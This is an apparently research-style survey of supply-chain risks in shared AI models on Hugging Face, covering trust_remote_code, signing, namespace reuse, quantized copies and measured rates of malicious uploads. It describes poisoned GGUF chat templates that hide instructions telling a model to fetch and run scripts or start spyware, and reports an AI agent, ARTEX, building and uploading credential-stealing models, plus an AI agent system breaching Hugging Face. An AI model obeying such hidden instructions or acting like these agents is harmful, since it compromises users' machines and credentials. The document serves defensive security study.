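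Other developers objected to running the code, some because of company security rules and others because they were entering models in public rankings that prohibited it. A common way around the setting was to download the Python files, edit them, and load the edited copy. This takes work, and the user has to maintain the copy, but it gives them a chance to read the code, and the author's later changes can't affect the copy.

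Siddiq and colleagues found three recurring misunderstandings:

- Some developers thought that `trust_remote_code=True` only let the library read metadata, meaning descriptive information about the model. In fact it lets the author's Python files run.
- Some confused the setting with pinning. They believed that choosing a revision also gave permission to run code, or that giving permission also fixed the version.
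- Some expected the setting to work the same way for every model and framework, though support for it varies.

The second mistake is risky only when a user gives permission and believes that this has also fixed the version. The model works, so the user has no reason to notice that the author can still change the code later. A user who pins a revision but forgets the permission is simply asked for it or gets an error.

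These discussions can't show how many users misunderstand the setting. About 85% of them were GitHub issues and pull requests, where people report problems or propose changes to software, so someone who copied a command and had no trouble with it would not appear. Such users get little warning, because the sample code on Hugging Face's model pages has none next to `trust_remote_code=True`, according to Siddiq and colleagues.

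## What do users check before they load a model, and what could they check?

People who choose a model from a hub mostly want to know whether it suits their task. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* and heard similar accounts of how they choose. The users decided whether to reuse a model, searched for a suitable design, tried some candidates by downloading, fine-tuning and testing them, and put the best one into service. They therefore loaded models before they knew much about them, including some they didn't end up using.

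Almost all of the 12 interviewees thought popularity was important. One took it as a sign of the community's trust in a model, and another said that a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good one to try first. Many also preferred models from companies such as Google and Meta. However, the interviewers asked whether popularity was useful, so some people may have agreed with a point they wouldn't have raised themselves.

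Ten of the 12 complained that models lacked information, such as details of the training data or license. Nine had found gaps between a model's claimed and actual performance. Only three brought up security or privacy. The paper's examples are sending private data to Hugging Face's servers, a chatbot trained on a racist forum, and models with hidden bad behavior. None involves a file that runs code while it loads.

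The 12 interviewees were a small and unusual sample. Jiang and colleagues ranked Hugging Face's users by how many models they had uploaded, contacted the top 50 paying users and the top 50 others, and interviewed those who responded. Nine of the 12 had paid accounts, and one had uploaded 2,500 models. The researchers heard no new themes after the seventh interview, but that may be because the interviewees had such similar habits. Even if the sample had been random, three out of 12 would be consistent with anything from about 5% to 57% of all users.

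### Newer evidence on what people check

*Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) examined 455 discussions from Hugging Face's forum, posted between its opening in July 2020 and June 2023. Of the 737 problems it identified, only nine (1.22%) were about privacy or security. This is weak evidence that users weren't worried about these issues, because people post mainly when something doesn't work, as in the discussions of `trust_remote_code`.

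*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked directly about security. The respondents were 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face ("producers") and 95 who use its models in software on GitHub ("consumers"). The table shows how many rated each kind of information as critical when choosing a model.

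| Information | Producers (%) | Consumers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2 | 40.3 |
| Documentation | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| License | 48.8 | 34.7 |
| Which model it derives from | 48.8 | 25.0 |
| Benchmark results | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| Download statistics | 22.0 | 13.9 |
| Known organization | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| Number of likes | 2.4 | 8.3 |

Popularity looks much less important here than in the interviews. Part of the difference may come from the question, since someone can find download counts useful without calling them critical. People may also rely on popularity without noticing. A user who picks the smallest of the ten most popular models will probably remember choosing it for its size.

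Few respondents said it was critical that a model come from a known organization, yet 48% of producers and 24.2% of consumers said they used an organization's reputation to verify the model they were building on. Tags and model cards were the most common means of verification (60% and 40%). Only 24% of producers and 14.7% of consumers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights.

Ajibode and colleagues also asked people to pick their three main worries about reusing models. Among producers, 22% picked security vulnerabilities in weights or code, as did 18.9% of consumers. Consumers most often picked performance that didn't match the claims (42.1%), which nine of the 12 interviewees had also complained about. The survey reached a wider group than the interviews, but only about 5% of invited consumers took part, and people who care about documentation may be more willing to answer questions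 about it.

Some users leave the checking to the hub. In a survey of practitioners by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people (73.6%) said they would feel more comfortable loading shared models from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

Researchers have also looked for checks in users' code. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe, though a flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. The study found the names of these models in 5,040 GitHub repositories and searched 1,156 of the Python files for recurring patterns in how programs used the models. Programs often passed the name straight to a loading function. None of the patterns included a step to verify where the model came from or to make the file safe.

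Some developers may check models in ways this study would miss. Those who examined these models and rejected them would not be in the sample. The method kept only the most frequent patterns for each framework, so it could have missed a precaution that a few projects took. It also removed most text values from the code before comparing programs, probably including any pinned commit IDs. The code also wouldn't show whether a developer had read a model's files in a web browser. But if automatic checks of a model's origin were common, some should have appeared in the 1,156 files.

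### Downloads, badges and model cards

A download count records how often computers have fetched a model. A high count is some evidence of quality, because people tend to stop using models that don't work. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites research in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had better model cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded.

But a computer can fetch a model many times without anyone looking at it. When Jiang and colleagues took their measurements in 2022, a language model called SpanBERT was the ninth most downloaded on the site, with 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card. The site listed 18,348 users, so for each of them there were

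6,900,000 / 18,348 ≈ 376

downloads of this one model every month. People can download models without an account, but much of the total probably came from programs that fetch the model whenever they start.

A popular model's download count also stays high if an intruder replaces its weights, so users can't tell from the count whether the file has changed. Even for an unchanged file, a large number of users is evidence of safety only if some of them would have noticed an attack and reported it. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the most widely used flagged model, apart from models made for software tests, was a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories.

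To get a verified badge, an organization has to show Hugging Face that it controls a web domain, which is good evidence of who runs the account. Jiang and colleagues found that 199 of 6,243 organizations (3.19%) had one, so a missing badge meant very little, and a user who insisted on one would have ruled out most organizations. At the time, any member with permission to edit an organization's models could change all of them, so an attacker who stole one such member's password could have altered any of a verified organization's models.

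A model's author writes its card, and nobody has to approve it. Jiang and colleagues judged the documentation missing or inadequate for 80% of models. In the 2026 survey, only 22% of producers said they had fully documented more than four-fifths of their models, and producers most often blamed lack of time for the gaps. A good card helps users choose a model and follow its license, but it is poor evidence of who made the model, because an impostor can copy the whole card from the original.

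A link to a Hugging Face repository from a paper or its researchers' website is better evidence of authorship than anything on the model's card. Anyone can write a card that links to a Google paper, but only Google's researchers can add a link to the repository in that paper or on their own website. Users can follow such a link in a few seconds. Academic publications were the second most common means of verification in the survey, used by 56% of producers and 34.7% of consumers.

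Pinning a commit ID is most useful after a user has checked the model in some other way. Someone who has followed the link from the paper and looked through the files can pin that commit and be sure of getting the same files next time.

### Signing commits

A signature can connect a file to a person or organization without relying on the site that hosts it. Hugging Face authors have been able to sign their commits for years, but Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in just 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). Only two verified organizations had signed anything.

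*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with sites that distribute other software. The table gives its results for 2023.

| Site | Contents | Signed (%) | Valid, of those signed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1 | 72.9 |
| Docker Hub | container images | 1.0 | 100 |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2 | 48.4 |
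| Hugging Face | models | 0.1 | 23.9 |

On Hugging Face, 296 of about 2.02 million commits had a valid signature, or roughly one in 6,800. But machine learning researchers were not unusual in this. Python and Docker developers rarely signed their work either, and Java developers did so because Maven Central required it. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no sign that well-known attacks, government advice or new industry standards led more people to sign. The rules of the site made the difference. (PyPI, which had discouraged signatures since 2018, stopped supporting them in May 2023.)

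Even a valid signature on Hugging Face had limited value. It covered one commit (a set of changes) rather than the whole model, so a repository could mix signed and unsigned commits. Hugging Face also didn't publish its users' public keys, which other people need to verify a signature. Without those keys, people had to trust the website's "verified" label, so a signature gave them little protection if someone broke into the site.

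### Signing a whole model

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs all of a model's files together. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explained that hubs gave users no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained. The group published the format of the signatures in June, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. To sign a model, the tool does the following:

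1. It computes a checksum for every file, including the weights, the configuration and the vocabulary, and lists them in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher should have.
3. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, without changing the model.

To verify the model, a user runs the tool on the downloaded files, and it recomputes their checksums and compares them with the manifest. It then uses the publisher's public key to confirm that the manifest was signed with the matching private key. An attacker who changes the weights can also change the manifest to match, as with ONNX's list of checksums, but can't sign the new manifest without the private key.

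This works only if users have the right public key. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that expired, missing or otherwise faulty public keys accounted for more than 99% of invalid signatures on Maven Central and PyPI. OpenSSF's tool can avoid long-lived keys by using Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process. The publisher first logs in through an existing account, such as a company email account. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires. A company can also watch the log for models signed in its name without permission.

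The user still has to know whose signature to expect. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite language models and tells users to run the tool with the address `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. If the check succeeds, the holder of that address signed these files. An impostor could sign a fake Granite model with a different address and put that address on the model's card. Anyone who copied it from there would see the check succeed. IBM gives the real address on its own website, where the impostor can't change it.

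### Who signs models now

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalog, since March 2025. According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, each has a "Signed" badge. To verify a model, a user installs a verification tool, downloads the model and its signature with separate commands, downloads Nvidia's certificate, and runs the check. The certificate also comes from Nvidia's catalog service, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier could detect the replacement.

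IBM calls its signatures an experimental feature for "security-conscious users". The user must first make sure that the folder contains exactly the published files, because an added file makes the check fail. (The instructions say to install version 1.0.1 of the tool and then give a command that installs version 1.1.1.)

Google tried to remove this work for publishers on Kaggle, its data science site. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload a model as usual and Kaggle signs it automatically with their Kaggle identity, verifies the signature and displays the result. Given what happened on Maven Central, this would probably get far more models signed than asking authors to sign them. But the signature proves only that a certain account uploaded the files. If a thief logs in with an author's password and uploads a malicious model, Kaggle will sign that too.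 A signature made during training would protect against this, as long as the thief couldn't also sign as the training system.

In September 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved *Signing ML Artifacts*, which extends signing to tamper-proof records about a model. OpenSSF plans to include details such as the training data and hardware in its signatures.

By mid-2026 some large publishers were signing their models, but users still had to check the signatures themselves. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies deliver models to their servers, reports that checking downloaded models "remains manual". One exception is an add-on from the Sigstore project, also distributed by Red Hat, that verifies a model before a server starts using it. Companies have to install the add-on and label the programs it should cover, and it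 does not check models that someone loads on a laptop with `from_pretrained`.

### Names that lead to the wrong model

An attacker can publish a model that looks like Google's without breaking into Google's account. They could create an account called `goog1e-bert`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and upload a copy of BERT that has the original card but an altered checkpoint. Security researchers call this typosquatting. Pinning doesn't help someone who has typed or copied the wrong name, because they would be pinning a version of the wrong model.

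Jiang and colleagues point out that attackers can also exploit demand for models that nobody has published yet. Whenever researchers publish a new design, people soon want versions of it for other languages and tasks. An attacker can look for a missing version and upload a model under a plausible name. Users then have no original to compare it with.

A correctly typed name can also lead to the wrong model. When a user or organization deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could register such a name, create a model under a deleted model's name, and wait for old programs to download it.

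They describe two situations. In the first, the owner deletes the account along with its models. Programs that use them fail with an error until the attacker uploads a replacement, so some developers may notice and switch to another model. In the second, the owner moves the models to another account before deleting the old one, perhaps after a company merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the same programs receive the attacker's model. The developers see no interruption, so they have no reason to look at their code.

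Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models. Google's Vertex AI listed several models whose authors no longer had accounts, and marked them as verified for use on the service. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their computer. When Vertex AI ran the model, they gained control of the isolated environment it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and gave them the permissions of the program that served the model. They removed their malicious code after both tests. On GitHub, they found thousands of repositories with names that an attacker could take over, including some popular projects.

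Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its list every day and blocks models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. The scan could still miss a model if an attacker registers the deleted account's name within hours, because the author would seem to exist again. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no change by either company and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Hugging Face could remove most of the risk by never reissuing the name of an account that had published models, though a few new users would have to pick a different name.

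Until then, pinning is a good defense against reused names, because the attacker's replacement would not include the pinned commit and the program would stop with an error. Saraf and Balassiano also advise companies to keep their own copies of important models and to search their code for names that no longer have an owner. They found such names in default settings, example notebooks and documentation, where developers might not think to look.

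### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

A signature covers one exact set of files. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original signature no longer applies. The new author can sign the result, but this proves only who published it. Users usually have to rely on a tag that the author adds to the repository to learn which model the author started from.

Users can infer little about a derived model from a clean original. Of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 3,765 were listed as derived from another model. Only 57 of these had a parent that was also flagged, so in most cases the problem probably entered with the derivative, or the scanner missed it in the parent.

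A model's problems can also carry over to its fine-tuned versions. Only four of the popular text classifier's 24 fine-tuned versions had moved to safetensors. The others still stored their weights in the older `.bin` files, and most had not been scanned. Someone who looked up one of these versions might see no warning, even though the original had one.

In the 2026 survey, only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers had traced a model's history beyond its immediate parent. The obstacles they cited most often were information scattered across sites and authors who didn't name the model they had started from. About one in seven used software for tracing models, and they didn't find it reliable.

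Compressed copies are a particular problem because many people run only those. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. People who run language models on their own computers often download quantized files in the GGUF format, usually made by someone other than the original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover these files.

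In principle, a suspicious user could quantize the original weights again and compare checksums. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of these, 198 contained usable files, and for 148 of those, the original weights and any extra data used in the quantization were available. But none of the 198 recorded all the details of the software that made the file, partly because the GGUF format has no place for them.

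These details matter because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to work out 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets

5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01.

If it rounds only at the end, it gets

5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088.

Some processors combine the two steps and others don't, depending on how the programmer compiled the software. Quantization programs do many such calculations to choose a scale for each block of weights. A tiny difference can change the scale and therefore the stored numbers. In one test, this had almost no effect on how well the model predicted text, but any difference in the stored numbers changes the checksum. A user who gets a mismatch therefore can't tell whether someone tampered with the file or just quantized the model on another computer.

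Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four models. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. When they also supplied the compiler setting and the number type for each array, they reproduced seven of the eight on an ordinary PC processor. Someone who guessed the missing details might be able to reproduce other files too, so missing records don't mean that the files are wrong.

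One proposal is that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of everything that went into it, including the exact software settings and checksums of the original weights and any extra data. Anyone could then repeat the quantization and compare the result. This is practical because quantization takes far less computing than training. Checking a fine-tuned model this way would mean training it again with the same data, which the author may not have released.

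Repeating the compression also can't reveal a problem in the original. If the original weights are malicious, a correctly compressed copy will be malicious too, and it will pass the check.

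## How often have shared models turned out to be malicious?

Published scans of Hugging Face have found from zero to more than 400 malicious models per million. The results vary because researchers looked for different kinds of attack and disagreed about what counts as malicious.

A scanner flags a file that contains something on its list of suspicious functions, and many flagged files are harmless. Others run hidden code when someone loads them, but only to show that it is possible, for instance by printing a message. Security researchers call these proofs of concept. A real attack is meant to steal data, take control of the computer, or make money from it. Proofs of concept and attacks can be hard to tell apart because both may contain a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to someone else's and lets that person run commands on the victim's machine.

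### Scans of models uploaded up to 2025

Jiang and colleagues copied 63,182 repositories from Hugging Face in August 2022, and Hugging Face's antivirus program, ClamAV, had flagged none of them. ClamAV looks for traditional malware, so it could easily miss a pickle containing a new line of malicious Python.

Even a perfect scanner could not have ruled out rare attacks with a sample of this size. If a fraction p of all models is malicious, the chance of finding none among n models is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Finding none in 63,182 is therefore compatible with a rate as high as

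3 / 63,182 ≈ 47 per million.

In 2024, the security company JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, around 20% of them opened a reverse shell. About 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch and the rest used Keras. JFrog said other security researchers might have uploaded some of the models, but these were still dangerous to anyone who loaded them.

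The first large academic study, *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), came out the same year. It examined 705,991 models from a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The study's software extracted code from pickles and Keras models without running it, then looked for suspicious combinations of steps, such as reading the user's login name and sending data over the network. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

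They found 91 malicious models in 705,991 repositories, or about 129 per million. Excluding the 133,058 repositories that had no model in them, the rate is 159 per million. Of the 91 malicious models, 76 used pickle or one of its variants, and the other 15 were Keras models. The oldest malicious upload dated from March 2022, five months before Jiang and colleagues made their copy.

The 91 models include some proofs of concept. Ten came from a single account, `star23`, whose owner had labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them. Zhao and colleagues still treated them as a threat, because they opened reverse shells to outside servers in several countries. The clearest case of theft was a dataset whose loading script collected passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server.

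In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two more models with reverse shells, which Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. The uploader had packed the files in an unusual way that interfered with the scan and also kept PyTorch's standard function from loading them, so they posed little danger to someone loading them the usual way. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an attack on real users. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of hearing about them and improved its scanner.

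*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) found 23 malicious files among 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face models uploaded or changed in 2025, a rate of 295 per million. The researchers loaded the files in an isolated environment, flagged any that took actions a normal model has no reason to take, and confirmed by hand that all 23 flagged files were malicious. The actions ranged from running operating system commands to opening reverse shells. The researchers had switched off the frameworks' safety settings, including PyTorch's restricted pickle reader, so some of these files would have failed to run their code on an up-to-date computer with normal settings.

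### Counting malicious behavior in 2026

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, also ran models instead of only reading their files. Their program, ModelShield, loads a model, gives it made-up input, and records each request to the operating system, such as a request to open a file or connect to another computer. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 attack patterns, such as reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address.

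Ali and Case tested 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones. Of these, 30 started a shell or another program and 14 connected to other computers (some did both). But they describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was a reverse shell posing as a small version of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. Its weights file was 10 kilobytes, though a model of that kind needs about 300 megabytes. The fake model was downloaded 108 times in three days. The other model collected information about the computer it ran on and sent it to outside servers.

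They kept scanning until August 19 and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, again including two cases of real-world malware. Over the whole period, the rate was

146 / 329,164 ≈ 444 per million

for everything they counted as malicious, and

4 / 329,164 ≈ 12 per million

for real-world malware. With only four cases, the second figure is rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per million.

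Ali and Case found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope or 10,000 on Kaggle. The rate they first measured on Hugging Face would have meant about 12 on ModelScope and four on Kaggle. The difference on ModelScope is too large to be chance, and it fits their view that both attackers and security researchers mostly target Hugging Face.

All of these totals depend on the definition of "malicious". Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 malicious models to test their pickle loader, and later teams reused the collection. Ali and Case ran all 84 and found that 16 only printed something, four only wrote a harmless file, such as `YOUAREHACKED.txt`, and one had no hidden code. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* reclassified 21 of the same models as harmless because they could not damage a computer. Some of the 84 came from the repositories behind the study by Zhao and colleagues, so that study's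 total of 91 probably includes similar files.

Flagged files are a much larger group. By May 2026, Protect AI had scanned more than four million models and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is roughly 1.3% of the models, or about 13,000 per million. Ali and Case's work suggests how few of these are likely to be attacks. They ran four scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. After checking by hand, they confirmed eight as malicious:

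8 / 565 ≈ 1.4%.

The other 557 used suspicious functions for ordinary purposes. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same thing with `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. It appeared 3,775 times in the pickles they checked, and they found no attacks that used it.

### Four campaigns in 2026

Some of the year's best-documented attacks came to light through investigations of particular accounts and not through a count of the whole site.

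On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository with a name and model card that imitated an OpenAI release. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Its instructions told users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Loading only the model files would not have started this program.

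In October, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2. According to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the findings, Python files in the repository ran before any weights loaded if a user had switched on `trust_remote_code`. The files installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and some versions also opened a reverse shell. The most popular repository contained no model. Hugging Face's scanners missed the malicious code because it was in ordinary Python files.

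Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A copy of the main one was still online when Antipov's report came out on October 31.

An AI agent did most of the work in the next campaign. On November 24, JFrog reported that the agent, called ARTEX and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded fake models that stole passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts that the agent tested the first fake model on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it. The test sent the agent's keys to a Hugging Face repository, where JFrog found them. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

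Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Only two of the 13 were fake models designed to steal data. Nine were broken repositories that the agent had used for tests, and the names of the last two, `loot` and `lootrepo`, suggest that they were for storing stolen data. The campaign could therefore count as 13 malicious repositories, two malicious models or one attacker.

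As part of Malspark, a security project, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories two days later, on November 26, and reported that five were malicious. All five contained GGUF files, which usually include a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions that the user never sees.

In three of the repositories, the words "What is" triggered an instruction in the template for the model to download and run a script. This could work only if the model was controlling an agent with permission to run commands. The other two contained Windows spyware, hidden after the weights in a part of the file that the software running the model doesn't read. Their templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the spyware. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen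 auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that somebody had to run this command, since loading the file did not start the spyware.

Ten months earlier, in January 2026, Hodgkinson had looked for such templates and found none. For *Trust at Inference Time*, he collected the templates from about 156,000 GGUF models, removed duplicates, and read the roughly 50 that remained. The five later cases may mean that attackers had started using the method, but five repositories from two accounts are too few to show that it became more common. If attackers had been equally common in January, Hodgkinson would have found about 1.4 of them on average, with a one in four chance of finding none.

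### From counts to rates

Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the repositories in Düzgün's scan were GGUF repositories. The five malicious ones therefore give two rates:

5 / 3,273,389 ≈ 1.5 per million repositories

5 / 226,310 ≈ 22 per million GGUF repositories.

The second figure is more useful to someone who runs GGUF files, because the other three million repositories could not have contained this combination of template and hidden program in one file. The first figure makes Hugging Face as a whole look safer than the scan can show. Malspark's published tool detects poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so it would not count a reverse shell in a pickle file.

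The table compares the scans that have a known total.

| Scan | What it covered | What counted as malicious | Found | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 63,182 repositories, August 2022 | malware known to ClamAV | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models, July 2024 | harmful code, including proofs of concept | 91 | 129 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* | 77,974 files from repositories updated in 2025 | harmful actions during loading | 23 | 295 |
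| Hodgkinson | about 156,000 GGUF models, January 2026 | harmful chat templates | 0 | 0 |
| Ali and Case | 329,164 models, March to August 2026 | harmful actions during loading or use | 146 | 444 |
| Ali and Case | the same models | real-world malware | 4 | 12 |
| Düzgün | 226,310 GGUF repositories, November 2026 | poisoned templates and hidden programs | 5 | 22 |

The rate in the table rises from 129 to 444 per million between 2024 and 2026, but this doesn't establish a trend because the methods also changed. The later studies used programs that could record what a model did when it ran. The two rates closest to a count of real attacks, 12 and 22 per million, are similar, but they cover different methods of attack and are based on nine models in total.

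### Why these rates are not a user's risk

Suppose someone had picked 20 GGUF repositories at random on the day of Düzgün's scan. The chance of getting at least one of the five malicious ones would have been about

20 × 22 / 1,000,000 = 0.00044,

or one in 2,300. But people do not pick models at random. Many download the same few popular ones from well-known companies, and their risk is probably lower than this. All five malicious repositories advertised models with their safety training removed, usually under names containing "uncensored". People who want those often have to get them from accounts they know nothing about, so their risk is probably higher.

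A count of repositories also gives each one the same weight. The most popular fake Qwen2 repository would have added only one to a scan's total, though it had 28,412 downloads by October 28, almost 12 times as many as Düzgün's five finds combined.

The attackers in all four campaigns uploaded new repositories. Someone who altered a popular existing model could reach far more people. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

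A scan of the whole site undercounts attacks because it misses models that have already been removed. If attackers upload one malicious model every day and Hugging Face removes each after two days, a scan will find about two of the 365 uploaded in a year. Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories on November 24, so Düzgün's scan two days later could not include them. Ali and Case tested new uploads over several months, which is one reason their rate is so much higher.

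Scanners also miss malicious models. Ali and Case compared four scanners on the 41 malicious models from their first scan. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, detected 56%, and the others ranged from 29% to 93%. ModelShield detected all 41, but only because it had found them originally. In a fairer test on 10,000 models, which pooled the detections of all the scanners, ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their hidden code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

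A program that watches models run can also miss an attack that waits for a certain date or input, or that works only on Windows when the test computer runs Linux. Hugging Face's antivirus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, and many language models are larger.

### Downloads and infections

Düzgün wrote in the headline that the five GGUF models "Reached 2400+ Victims". The figure comes from 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

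Probably far fewer people ran the hidden Windows program than downloaded the two models that contained it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 1,488 and 458 downloads for the models. The attacker uploaded them on November 22 and 24 with harmless templates, and added the malicious instructions only on November 26. Anyone who downloaded a model before then got the hidden program without the instructions to start it. Later users had to be on a Windows computer and run the command that the model printed.

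The total also leaves out copies on other sites. By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick found one of the files on Ollama, another service for sharing models, where its page showed 173 downloads. The copy's SHA256 checksum matched that of the malicious file from Hugging Face.

Some download counts are probably too high. One of the later malware samples that Ali and Case found had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, a lot for an unknown model. Automatic copying or scanning could account for many of them. Attackers can also inflate the numbers on purpose. The fake OpenAI repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that both numbers were almost certainly artificial, and found that 657 of the likes came from accounts with names in one of two predictable patterns, such as a first name, a last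 name and three digits.

The best evidence of actual harm comes from the fake Qwen2 models, because cryptocurrency payments leave a record. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from the same cluster, start earning cryptocurrency for the attacker at the same time. They stopped after about six minutes, possibly because an administrator noticed.

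## Did open-science habits make loading seem safe?

People loaded strangers' checkpoints for years before anyone counted the malicious ones. PyTorch users had exchanged pickles since 2017, while the earliest scan of Hugging Face with a known total dates from August 2022. Their confidence therefore came from something other than measurement. One possible source is open science, the practice of sharing papers, data and code so that others can check and reuse them. The argument has five steps:

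1. Researchers treated a trained model as a research result that readers could use to check a paper and build on it.
2. Authors put their names on the models they released, and would have damaged their careers by releasing a harmful one.
3. The field praised people who shared their models and was suspicious of people who refused.
4. Researchers therefore received a checkpoint as they would a dataset or a figure. They might doubt that it was correct, but not that it was safe to open.
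5. As sharing grew, engineers, students and hobbyists picked up the habit, although they often knew nothing about the people who had made the files.

The evidence for the first three steps is good. On its page for the Caffe model zoo, BAIR names the person who trained each of its own models, thanks other contributors for sharing theirs, and connects the release to "the academic mission of the university". BAIR also says that authors may attach conditions "such as citation and license", the usual obligations of someone who uses a colleague's work. Five years later, PyTorch presented its Hub as a tool for reproducible research and linked the models to their papers. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it had to defend the decision for months.

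The fourth step is weaker. Researchers can regard a model as a research result and still know that opening it runs code, just as they know this about running a colleague's program. An author's good reputation also doesn't protect against an intruder on the author's server.

The fifth step is hard to test. If people outside research load models carelessly, a supporter of the argument can say they copied the researchers, and if they load them carefully, that they never belonged to the community. Neither outcome supports the argument much, because it fits both. A better test is to look at why people felt safe.

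### Three other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that people thought model files held only numbers. The word "weights" suggests a table of numbers, which was accurate for the word2vec vectors and the original VGG networks. PyTorch's `.pth` files could hold more than numbers, but they looked the same to people who downloaded them. Anyone who believed a file was only numbers had little reason to ask who made it.

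People may also have extended their trust in open-source software to models. A programmer who installs a Python package usually gets several others that it depends on, all written by strangers. Few programmers could get any work done if they read all this code first. Next to all those packages, one model from a well-known site could seem to add little risk.

People may also have judged, correctly, that attacks were rare. Consider someone who loads 50 models a year, picked at random, at Ali and Case's rate of 12 real attacks per million. The expected number of infections per year is

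50 × 12 / 1,000,000 = 0.0006.

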